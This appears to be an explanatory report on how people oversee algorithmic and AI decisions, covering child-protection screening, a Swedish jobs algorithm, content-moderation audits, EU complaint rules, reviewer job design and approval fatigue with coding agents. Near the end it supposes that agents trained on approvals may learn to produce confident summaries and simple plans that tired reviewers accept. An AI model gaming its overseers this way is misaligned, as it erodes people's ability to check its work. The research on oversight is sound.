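The call workers did much better when the score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The call workers therefore seem to have noticed real danger.

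The workers as a group weren't ignoring the tool, although a worwho ignored the scores and relied entirely on the phone call might have produced a similar pattern. After the county introduced the tool, the share of the highest-risk calls that workers investigated rose from 58% to 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the underlying records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. New staff, who would learn with the tool already in place, might do worse.

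Evidence from Sweden points the other way. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied an algorithm that the public employment service uses, meant to direct support to the people least likely to find work on their own. It recommends either independent job search or a support programme, such as coaching or vocational training, and a caseworker decides after a remote meeting. Jobseekers choose a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so they reach caseworkers as if at random, and differences between caseworkers' results can't easily be due to some having harder cases.

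Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers. Nobody can observe how people on a programme would have done without it, so she looked at those left to search for work alone. If programmes go to the people who need them most, most of those left out should find jobs. She estimated what the employment rate among people left out would have been if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm while filling the same share of programme places. Caseworkers' deviations from the algorithm lowered this rate by 1.3 percentage points, or 2.2%, which implies a fall from about 59% to 58%. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure.

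According to the employment service, the algorithm classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on data about a person's postcode because the service had little usable data about individuals. Jobseekers whose caseworkers deviated more from the algorithm were less likely to find work overall, so the caseworkers were not passing over people in greater need to help those who would benefit most.

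Poor prediction doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Caseworkers had to give a reason for some deviations, and when they kept people off a programme because of their good job prospects, those people found work more often than a random selection would have. Caseworkers may also have had aims that Rambjer's measure doesn't capture. For example, the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers partly corrected this by sending more natives to programmes. This lowered employment among natives but didn't change it among immigrants.

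These deviations weren't necessarily resistance. The service expected caseworkers to make an overall assessment, and they could correct the algorithm's inputs and run it again. The data had no direct record of the decision, so Rambjer partly inferred it from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. Some apparent deviations may therefore be cases where the programme started later.

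The Swedish and American results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. The call workers could see correct records that contradicted a faulty score. The Swedish caseworkers were mostly second-guessing a forecast that had worked as intended, and any forecast about individuals will often be wrong in ways nobody can detect at the time. The call workers might have looked less impressive if De-Arteaga and colleagues had judged every override by what later happened to the child, and the Swedish caseworkers might have looked better if Rambjer had isolated files with wrong data. An override that cites a specific fact, such as a misplaced comma, therefore deserves more confidence than one based on a general impression of the person.

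Reviewers may also reject recommendations mainly because they disagree with them. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for one version of this, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the first of their experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, 605 participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

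The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. They suspect the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the result might also reflect other differences between civil servants and the public, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

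In another experiment published in 2023, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen had Dutch police officers use a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers would correct a faulty system when their intuition was sound, but they would also reject good advice that contradicted a prejudice and accept bad advice that confirmed one.

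This may help explain why the call workers in Allegheny County caught scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. Child protection workers worry most about missing a child in danger. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland in which judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but went along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenders.

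A benefits reviewer who believes most claimants are honest might catch nearly every payment the AI system wrongly stops but miss the ones it wrongly approves. A colleague who suspects most claimants of cheating might do the reverse. An office that tested reviewers by planting only wrongful stops would rate the trusting reviewer as excellent and the suspicious one as careless, so it needs to plant both kinds of error.

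## Content moderation: accurate work under tight control

Content moderators have almost no say in the rules they apply and rarely see what their decisions achieve. Many still have to be accurate, whether or not they see any point in the work, because their employers check their decisions closely and can dismiss them for poor results. Alienation alone therefore doesn't determine how carefully people work, or moderators would be among the most careless reviewers.

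Social media companies use software to look for posts that break their rules, and they pay people to judge many of the posts that the software can't settle. Sarah Roberts, an American information scholar, described this work in her 2019 book *Behind the Screen*. According to di Bella, Roberts interviewed moderators from Silicon Valley to the Philippines and found four kinds of workplace: in-house teams, boutique firms, call centres and websites that pay for tiny tasks. *Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) quotes her description of the outsourced work as "rote, repetitive, quota-driven, queue based". It also draws on 35 interviews held in India in early 2019, though only nine were with moderators and no international social media company took part.

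### One video from flag to appeal

Suppose a woman who has recovered from an eating disorder posts a video to warn others, and includes photographs from when she was ill. The platform's software flags it for glorifying eating disorders.

Moderators and managers told Ahmad that software removes the most extreme material, such as child sexual abuse, before a person sees it. This video is less clear-cut, so it goes into a moderator's queue. Depending on the contract, she may be able to delete a post and ban the user, or only tag the post with the rule it breaks. She tags this one as promoting eating disorders, and the next post appears.

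A content moderator has very little time for each case. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* reports that one moderator told the labour rights group Equidem he handled 700 to 1,000 cases in a shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. Those figures don't fill a working day, since 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take under three and a half hours. But even if he spread 700 cases over eight hours, he would have only about 41 seconds for each.

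A quality analyst may then check the moderator's decision, and under some contracts the analyst makes the final decision. The platform removes the video, the woman complains, and a second reviewer sees that it is about recovery and restores it. Ahmad doesn't describe any step in which the first moderator would learn of this. Unless her company passes such results on, as some may, the moderator knows only whether the analyst agreed with her. She also wouldn't have learned whether the video helped anyone if she had left it up.

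She is clearly powerless in the policy alienation sense. The social media company writes the rules and sets the standards for the software, while a supplier hires and disciplines her. Her supervisor may also be unable to change a bad rule. She has signed a non-disclosure agreement, so she can't discuss the process with outsiders. Ahmad found little collective resistance. Citing *Moderating in Obscurity*, her 2022 chapter with Martin Krzywdzinski, Ahmad describes moderators building careers by moving between employers, which is exit in Hirschman's terms.

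It is less clear whether moderators found their work meaningless. Some agreed with their managers that they had to "guard the world against harmful content on social media". They may have believed this, or they may have repeated the company's message because it made the job easier to bear. If they believed it, they would score low on societal meaninglessness despite having little power and seeing few results. In that case, their sense of purpose may help keep them careful, in addition to close auditing.

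### Whether accuracy means scrutiny

Moderators in India must decide within seconds and be at least 95% accurate while policies keep changing, according to NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, a summary by researchers who interviewed them. Ahmad reports that a moderator who keeps missing her targets first gets warnings, then simpler work. If she still doesn't improve, she has to leave after a notice period of one to three months without her usual wages.

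Auditors typically count a decision as accurate if it matches their own reading of the rules. How well this measures attention depends on the share of flagged posts that break the rules. A moderator who removes every flagged post without looking at it will score 60% if 60% of them break the rules, and will soon lose her job. If 97% do, she will score 97% and beat her accuracy target. Accuracy audits can therefore expose rubber-stamping when the software is often wrong, but not when it is nearly always right.

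Even in a mixed queue, the score measures only whether the moderator applies the rules as the auditor does. Suppose 4% of the posts are recovery videos, which the auditor thinks the rules forbid, and the moderator agrees with the auditor on 97% of the other posts. She scores 97.1% if she removes the recovery videos, but only 93.1% if she leaves them up, which misses the target. She would get the same low score for leaving them up even if the auditor had misread the rule and its writers had meant to allow such videos.

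People who judge posts independently often disagree. *Venire* (2024) summarises two studies of volunteer Reddit moderators, which found disagreement rates of 13% and 23%. The volunteers' judgements differed from what had actually happened to the comments in 26% and 28% of cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers independently judged cases on which AI models had disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those cases were unusually hard, and commercial moderators may have more detailed rules than Reddit's volunteers. Still, moderators who reach 95% accuracy have probably learned how their auditors think as well as what the rules require.

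*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) offers more direct evidence that scoring people by agreement makes them conform. It studied Community Notes, where volunteers on the social network X rate notes that other users attach to misleading posts. X assesses contributors partly by whether their ratings match the eventual consensus. The study linked this to strategic conformity among contributors with minority views and to less activity on controversial posts. A method that preserved consistent disagreement predicted ratings better, so the disagreement contained useful information. A paid moderator has even more reason to guess what her auditor would decide, because she usually can't skip a difficult post as these volunteers could.

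Some conformity is desirable, because two people who post the same video should get the same result. But even a high accuracy target doesn't ensure that moderators choose the most suitable response. One moderator told the researchers in India that he or she would never recommend "de-ranking" a post (showing it to fewer people) because "it would take time". This is a single remark, but it suggests that a moderator under time pressure may choose whichever acceptable answer is quickest.

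### Errors that the auditors share

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) of Meta describe the same weakness among the people who assess automated moderation. They write that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible post within a defined area unless the law requires human review, and that people mostly measure how well the systems do. But those people share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they assess. If the people and the system misread a rule in the same way, the audit will show high accuracy. Reviewers who handle appeals may make the same mistake, so few reversals will contradict the audit.

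Appeals can still expose some errors. If a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it concedes that the removal was wrong by its own standard. The number of such reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, however few people appeal. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of at most 3% and reverses 47,000 removals. If all the reversals were based on the original evidence, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. Some may have been made for other reasons, such as goodwill, but the platform would still have missed its target unless these made up more than 36% of the reversals. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't apply this test to any real platform.

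In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed about 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as reporting that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of the year were "confirmed as correct". The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and decisions. Some of the reinstated videos may also have been removed in an earlier quarter. Agarwal and colleagues warn that comparing mismatched groups like these produces false findings.

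They also point out that EU law doesn't define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that it didn't reverse after a complaint, then raise its measured accuracy by granting fewer complaints. The law also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance that they could be judged against.

### Article 20(6) and the figures on human review

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users at least six months to complain to a platform about a moderation decision. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not solely by automated means (Article 20(6)). This rule already applies, unlike the AI Act's oversight duties.

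The DSA requires human involvement only in handling complaints, so platforms can leave the original decision entirely to software. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. By then, TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

The word "supervision" also doesn't clearly require a person to examine every complaint, so a platform might argue that one employee can supervise software that settles thousands. But meaningful review would be affordable. Platforms receive up to 2.5 million complaints a month, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. Spending a minute on each would take about 280 people working 150 hours a month.

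Language could be a bigger obstacle. The same study found that Facebook and Instagram together reported 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish but only one who speaks Maltese. If that moderator made the original decision, no one else on the list could review it in Maltese.

Users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). If complaint reviewers routinely confirmed earlier decisions, the rate would be far lower. But the Commission's figures don't show how many of those complaints a person read, or whether the platforms reversed the right decisions. Records of restored posts can also include bulk corrections after a software fault, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

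Users can then take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This suggests that outsiders find errors that insiders miss or won't concede. It doesn't show that platforms are wrong half the time, because the sample is tiny and users chose which cases to pursue. Courthouse News reports that the bodies' rulings aren't binding, though platforms have to engage with them in good faith.

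Platforms also publish figures on how well their automated moderation works. The table shows some of these figures for the second half of 2025, as collected in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the system caught.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
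|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube reports that its system is 98.9% accurate and catches almost no violations. Both could be true if nearly all posts are harmless, just as a benefits reviewer who approves everything is right 97% of the time. TikTok's recall, 93.8%, is the same as the share of violating content that it reported handling without human review in that period. If TikTok treats the two as the same measure, its recall leaves out every undetected violation.

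The reports also make it hard to tell how much reviewing people do. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but marked no decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database. X marked nearly all its decisions there as made without automation. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the post appeared.

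### Moderators who train their replacements

Companies often use moderators' decisions to train moderation software, so those decisions can have an effect the moderators don't see. In 2025 TikTok planned to cut about 165 of its 400 jobs in Berlin, including 150 in the Trust and Safety department, which moderates content. It intended to replace the staff with AI or outside contractors (Eurofound, 2025). According to heise online's *Berlin*, the moderators had trained the AI that was replacing them. Desmarais (2025) reports for Euronews that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, trained it. Both could be right if ByteDance used the moderators' decisions to build the models, but neither report establishes how much those decisions contributed.

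A moderator who learns that her decisions train her replacement can see that her work isn't meaningless, but she may not want the effect it has. Her careful work might also help users, so the value to her of a correction (v in the condition for checking a case) might rise or fall. One decision among millions would hardly change the model, so deliberate mistakes wouldn't save her job. Resentment might still make her less careful, but nobody appears to have measured whether the Berlin moderators' accuracy fell.

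TikTok's moderators in Germany went on strike in July and again in September 2025. According to ZNetwork's *Workers at Germany’s TikTok Go on Strike*, one of them, Hannah, said she knew immediately when a video glorified eating disorders, whereas AI "doesn't understand context". She had a job to defend, and her remark doesn't show how often the software misses such videos, but she didn't sound like someone who found her work pointless. Like the midwives who disliked one policy but not their profession, she could object to how her employer was using AI and still value moderating.

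Training software on moderators' decisions may also make a shared mistake permanent. If auditors treat recovery videos as violations, moderators learn to remove them, and the software learns the same rule from the moderators' decisions. The auditors then judge the software accurate because it repeats their mistake. This is an inference from how the process works; researchers have not observed it at TikTok.

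The distress that moderation causes is a separate problem from alienation. Monsumi Murmu, a 26-year-old in the Indian state of Jharkhand, views at least 800 videos and images of violence and abuse a day to help train AI, according to The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate*. The sociologist Milagros Miceli calls emotional numbing a key feature of such work. A moderator can be convinced that her work protects children and still suffer from what she sees. Giving her more authority wouldn't prevent that, but showing her fewer such videos might. TikTok says its technology reduces the number of harmful videos its moderators have to watch, which would help them even if it left them with less influence.

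Numbing and alienation can look alike from the outside, since either might make someone react less to a disturbing post. Ahmad notes that queues for hate speech and violence contain much more distressing material than those for online marketplaces. Researchers could compare moderators who have the same employer, targets and authority but work on different queues. If those on the violent queue missed more errors of similar difficulty, powerlessness alone couldn't explain the difference.

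### What close checking can keep up

Auditing gives a moderator a reason to look at a post even if she doubts that her decision matters. In the experiment where workers knew that nobody would keep or check their labels, they became less precise. A moderator expects someone to check her decisions, and her job depends on the result. Auditing therefore plausibly keeps moderators fast and consistent, although the evidence is mostly employers' targets and workers' accounts. None of the studies discussed here compares similar moderators with and without audits.

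Auditing gives her much less reason to question a rule or the software. Her score falls if she misses a violation that the auditor would have spotted, but not if she fails to notice that a rule is removing videos that help people recover. If she does notice and acts on it, her score may fall. She might notice anyway, because she sees hundreds of posts a day and may understand the language and context better than the people who wrote the rule.

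A moderator who thinks a rule is wrong needs someone to tell. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ and India's Aapti Institute, finds that workers have fewer ways to discuss problems or challenge a practice when software replaces supervisors. At one firm, a worker under strain was able to talk to a supervisor about a lighter workload. A moderator who can only choose a tag cannot record both that a post breaks the rule and that the rule is wrong.

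## Role designs that keep reviewers scrutinising

Close checking can keep a reviewer accurate by her auditor's standard. To get her to catch errors the auditor would miss as well, an organisation has to give her a job in which reading each case properly is worth the effort. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but have tested few of them on people who oversee AI. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a study of AI in American public benefits informed by officials, advocates and benefit recipients, found no concrete answer in existing research about which oversight techniques suit benefits work. The case for most designs therefore rests on how well each one fits a known cause of poor scrutiny.

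### The SMART model and twelve considerations

Work design is the branch of psychology that studies how the content and organisation of a job affect the person doing it. *The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) sorts the features of a good job under five headings: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. Faas and colleagues applied the model to oversight in their 2025 workshops, in which people checked tests that an AI system had graded. The table shows their twelve considerations, with an example for each heading.

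| Heading | Features of any job | Considerations for oversight | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied tasks and skills, information to process, problems to solve | Skill variety; meaningfulness of oversight | A separate area for students close to the pass mark |
| Mastery | Feedback and a clear role | Understanding the AI; understanding the role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise |
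| Autonomous | Control over decisions, timing and methods | Timing; method | Sorting options for choosing which tests to check |
| Relational | Support from others, a task that matters, contact with the people it helps | Relationship to peers; to affected people; to the AI | A "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers |
| Tolerable | Little overload and few conflicting demands | Role overload; role conflict | No "accept" button for individual tests |

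The SMART model covers more of the benefits reviewer's problems than policy alienation does. Autonomy is close to the opposite of operational powerlessness, and the relational heading includes the sense of helping clients, which is lost in client meaninglessness. SMART also covers monotony and overload, which can ruin her attention even if she believes in the work.

Parker and Knight surveyed 573 working people three times and found that each of the five headings predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through feelings such as finding the work meaningful. In a survey of 108 employees, scores on certain headings also correlated with their leaders' ratings of their work performance. Neither result concerns rare errors, and a reviewer could be satisfied and rated highly by her manager because she closes 100 files a day without raising objections.

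The workshops involved twelve people in four groups of three, two groups from computer science and two from psychology. All had graded tests before, but not with AI. After trying the task, they discussed what they had needed and built paper models of a better interface. They wanted to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful and have contact with other people or the AI. Faas and colleagues matched these wishes to SMART.

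One participant felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another, who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, had a better time than the rest of the group. The benefits reviewer might likewise enjoy looking for payments that the system wrongly stops, but if she looked only for those, she would miss the ones it wrongly approves.

Faas and colleagues offer the considerations as points for reflection, because improving one can worsen another. Too much freedom can leave people unsure what their job is, and a closer relationship with the people affected can make the responsibility harder to bear. One group gave its AI the form of a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good. That might make checking more pleasant, but Faas and colleagues warn that treating an AI as a companion can encourage people to rely on it too much. They didn't build the interfaces or measure whether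 the designs would help anyone catch errors.

### Overrides that stand and cost no more than approvals

In Poland, counsellors could approve a profile without explanation but had to justify any change in writing. A better role would let the reviewer's override stand unless someone gave her a written reason for reversing it, and would require no more paperwork for overriding than for approving. In the condition for checking a case, the first change raises a, the chance that a correction stands, and the second lowers k, the burden of overriding.

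Small obstacles can add up until a reviewer stops checking. With the earlier values, a three-minute check is worth 3.6 minutes to a reviewer whose corrections always stand and need no paperwork. A 20-minute override form reduces this to 3.2 minutes, and so does a supervisor who reverses one correction in ten. She would still check with either obstacle alone. With both, the check is worth 2.9 minutes, less than the three minutes it takes, so she stops, even though neither the supervisor nor the form's designer did anything very unreasonable.

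The office could equalise the paperwork by requiring a one-sentence explanation for every decision. At 30 seconds each, that would take 50 minutes a day for 100 files, and the reviewer would probably paste the same sentence into most of them. The office might do better to require no reasons at the time and discuss a random sample of her approvals and overrides with her each week.

The drawback of this design is that mistaken overrides also take effect. The Swedish caseworkers who departed from the employment service's algorithm made its decisions slightly worse on average. The office can limit the damage by handling overrides according to the harm they could do. If the reviewer overrides a recommendation to stop a benefit, the payment continues and the office can correct a mistake later. If she wants to stop a benefit that the system would pay, a second person could check her decision first.

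No experiment appears to have compared how many errors reviewers catch when overrides are easy and when they are difficult. The workshops also suggest that more direct control is not always better. Faas and colleagues report that participants kept slipping back into grading every test themselves. One group therefore separated finding errors from fixing them, and another suggested asking the AI to grade a test again. Some removed the "accept" button, so that people would act only when something was wrong. This makes approving even easier than overriding, and it leaves no record of whether anyone looked at the other tests. Reviewers may not need to correct each error by hand, as long as they know that someone will correct it.

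### Reports on what each correction changed

The benefits reviewer never learns that the claimant she helped was able to pay his rent. A short weekly report could show her that four of her overrides stood, that three claimants kept their payments, and that the supplier repaired the fault she reported in March. This helps when her work feels meaningless because she can't see its effects. It can also raise her estimate of a if she has wrongly assumed that nobody acts on her corrections.

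Most workshop participants put progress bars in their designs, which would show reviewers how much work they had done but not what it had achieved. Faas and colleagues suggest also showing reviewers how many AI errors they found and how many students passed because of their checks. The best evidence that such information motivates people comes from other jobs, particularly from the fundraising callers who met a scholarship student. It can't help much when reviewers' work has little effect, as with the tutors whose feedback changed their AI learning assistant only once.

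The content of the reports also matters. The prevalence effect was stronger in experiments that gave people feedback after every trial, and a message after each of 97 files without errors might do the same harm. The office should report mainly on corrections and on errors she missed that were found through appeals. If she heard only about grateful claimants, she would conclude that her current way of reading is good enough.

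Faas and colleagues warn that showing people how many cases they haven't checked may overwhelm them or convince them that they should check everything. Mitchell and colleagues call measuring reviewers a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to hope that nobody finds the errors they missed.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

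To address automation bias and keep the AI's recommendation from anchoring the reviewer's judgement, the software could show her the claimant's documents and ask for her decision before revealing the recommendation. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think when they would otherwise take a shortcut.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such features in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. One made people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, one made them wait for it and one showed it only if they asked. People followed the AI's wrong recommendations less often with these features than when they were simply shown the recommendation and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The features helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

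The dislike is a practical problem because managers often choose software by asking staff whether they like it. The benefit is also uneven, and the reviewers who most need a push to think may gain the least. We can't tell from a short experiment with volunteers whether the effect lasts. After a month, a tired reviewer might enter "pay" for every file, then look at the recommendation and change her answer to match.

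Mitchell and colleagues point out that when reviewers record a judgement before seeing the system's answer, they leave a trail that the organisation can examine afterwards. A reviewer who enters the same first answer whatever the file contains is as easy to spot in that trail as one who always switches to the system's answer.

The main drawback is the time she needs to decide every case from scratch. Doing this for all 100 files, at four and a half minutes each, defeats much of the purpose of using the AI. The office also has to avoid revealing the AI's recommendation through its choice of cases. If it sends her only those in which the AI recommends stopping a payment, she knows the recommendation before she opens the file.

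### Twenty selected files instead of a hundred

All of these designs would be easier if the reviewer had fewer files. In selective review, the office sends her only the cases that are more likely to be wrong or in which an error would do more harm. This gives her more time for each file, and a good selection also makes errors more common in her queue, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

Suppose a filter sends a reviewer 20 of the day's 100 recommendations, including two of the three errors. She spends ten minutes on each file and catches 85% of the errors in those files. In the earlier examples, a reviewer who handled all 100 files caught 60% of the errors in the files she examined properly. The 85% is an assumption, based on the reviewer having more time for each file and seeing errors more often when a filter is used.

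| What the reviewer does | Errors in the files she examines | Share of those she catches | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all 100 unread | 0 | None | 0 |
| Handles all 100 and examines a third of them | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Handles all 100 and examines every one | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Examines 20 chosen at random | 0.6 | 85% | 0.5 |
| Examines 20 from a filter that finds two errors in three | 2 | 85% | 1.7 |
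| Examines 20 from a filter that finds 90% of errors | 2.7 | 85% | 2.3 |

Selective review is better only if the filter is good enough. To beat a reviewer who examines every file, the filter has to place at least 71% of the errors among the 20 files it selects, but 24% is enough to beat a reviewer who examines only a third of the files. That is barely more than the 20% a random choice would include. An office should therefore measure how many errors its reviewers catch now before it decides how good a filter it needs.

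The selected queue also makes her effort easier to sustain, because she can underestimate the error rate by more before she gives up. When she handles 100 files, 3% are wrong, and she stops checking if she believes the rate is below 2.5%. With 20 selected files, 10% are wrong, and a ten-minute check is worthwhile as long as she believes the rate is above about 6%.

The obvious filter, one based on the AI's own confidence, misses errors the AI makes confidently. The misplaced comma might be one of these, because an income a hundred times too high looks like a very clear case of fraud. A simple rule that compares this year's income with last year's would catch it. One workshop participant wanted to begin with the tests the AI was least sure about, "where they need me most". The participants also wanted to check unusual answers and extreme marks, which could catch confident errors too.

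Whichever filter the office uses, someone has to look at what it leaves out. If the reviewer also examined five random files a day from the other 80, about once a month she would find an error of the kind the filter misses. That would protect few claimants directly, but the office would learn that the filter has a gap. Without the random files, the office could mistake a failed filter for a lack of errors.

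The other drawback is that 80 recommendations would take effect without anyone looking at them, which Article 22 of the GDPR may not allow. The office might have to send her every recommendation to stop or reduce a benefit, or find a law that permits it to automate the ones she doesn't review. A claimant among the 80 could fairly complain that nobody looked at his case, though that would also have been true under the old arrangement if his reviewer had been approving files unread.

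### Rotation, colleagues and unaided practice

Reviewing 20 files at 10 minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the random sample takes another 50 minutes. The office could use some of the remaining time to keep the reviewer alert and able to do the work.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, which address fatigue and monotony. These measures work even when the reviewer doesn't notice she is tired, whereas a prompt to think harder depends on the judgement that fatigue has already weakened. But rotation reduces familiarity somewhat. A reviewer who moves to housing benefit every second week may be fresher but know less about each set of rules.

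The larger worry for Mitchell and colleagues is loss of skill or, as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". A caseworker learns to recognise a suspicious file by deciding cases, including some that she gets wrong. If the AI decides them all, experienced staff slowly lose this skill and new staff never develop it, and nobody notices until an unfamiliar problem arises. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the same danger in product development, where junior staff may lose the tasks that would have developed their judgement.

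The evidence for skill loss comes largely from other kinds of automation and from people who use AI for their own tasks. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that doesn't show that a benefits reviewer forgets the benefit rules. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

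Regular practice still seems sensible, and it can also serve as a blind second review. If the reviewer decides two files a day without the AI, at half an hour each, she spends about 13% of her time on practice. The office can then compare her decisions with the recommendations she didn't see. Ten reviewers would produce about 5,000 such comparisons a year. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, about 150 of those cases would contain an error, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for.

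Discussing cases with colleagues makes reviewers less isolated and can reveal patterns. One reviewer who sees a blank address field treats it as an oddity, but three who compare notes may realise that the system has a fault. If ten reviewers meet for an hour a week, the meeting takes up time in which they could together review about 130 files at the current pace. Workshop participants thought that sharing strange cases would motivate them, and the tutors in the later study valued doing so.

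Colleagues can also talk each other out of correct decisions, especially if the most senior person speaks first. Reviewers should therefore record their own decisions before discussing a case. None of the studies shows that rotation, discussion or unaided practice helps people who oversee AI catch more errors.

### People who approve the work they are waiting for

A programmer who uses an AI agent to finish a feature by Friday often also approves the agent's actions. As Mitchell and colleagues describe, she has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to have side effects. The agent produces plans, messages and file changes faster than she can read them. It also keeps interrupting her with requests for permission, which can lead to approval fatigue.

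Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, which makes them hard to give up.

She wants code that works, so she has more reason to look for some errors than a reviewer with no stake in the result. But if she finds a problem, she has to spend the evening fixing it, which raises k. If the error would harm only a customer or another team, v may be low as well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend role separation, in which the person overseeing the agent doesn't benefit when its output is approved. They also recommend removing productivity targets that penalise careful checking. In the benefits office, role separation would mean that the reviewer doesn't report to the manager whose bonus depends on closing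 files.

An independent reviewer doesn't know what the programmer was trying to do and has to reconstruct it from a long record. Doing this for every action would make most agents useless. A compromise is to let the agent read files and run tests freely, have the programmer approve ordinary changes, and send only the few dangerous actions, such as deleting customer data, to the independent reviewer. The programmer would then have fewer requests to approve and might read those that remain. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related changes so that the programmer can judge a complete piece of work instead of 30 fragments.

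Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals might affect future systems through a feedback loop, though they don't report having observed one. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train an agent, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that tired people accept, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

### Explanations that persuade

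When reviewers approve wrong recommendations, organisations often respond by having the AI explain its reasoning. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested this on 48 entries to a real global health competition held by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 other screeners decided which entries met the minimum standard. Depending on the condition, they worked alone, saw a recommendation from GPT-4, or saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

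Screeners who had AI help, with or without an explanation, were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those who had none. The explanation made no significant difference on factual criteria, but on criteria that depended on personal judgement, screeners followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones. Experts were just as susceptible as non-experts.

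More agreement would be good if the explanations helped people recognise sound advice. A later version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and found no such benefit. Both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but the group given explanations did no better than the group given only recommendations. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), a 2026 revision found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without an explanation. Explanations led people to reject more good entries, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

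"Good" here means an independent panel of experts would have let the entry through, though the panel could be wrong on matters of judgement. Some screeners also used the explanations well. When they clicked around more after a recommendation to reject an entry on factual grounds, they overrode it more often, particularly if it came with an explanation. But they may have clicked more because they were already sceptical.

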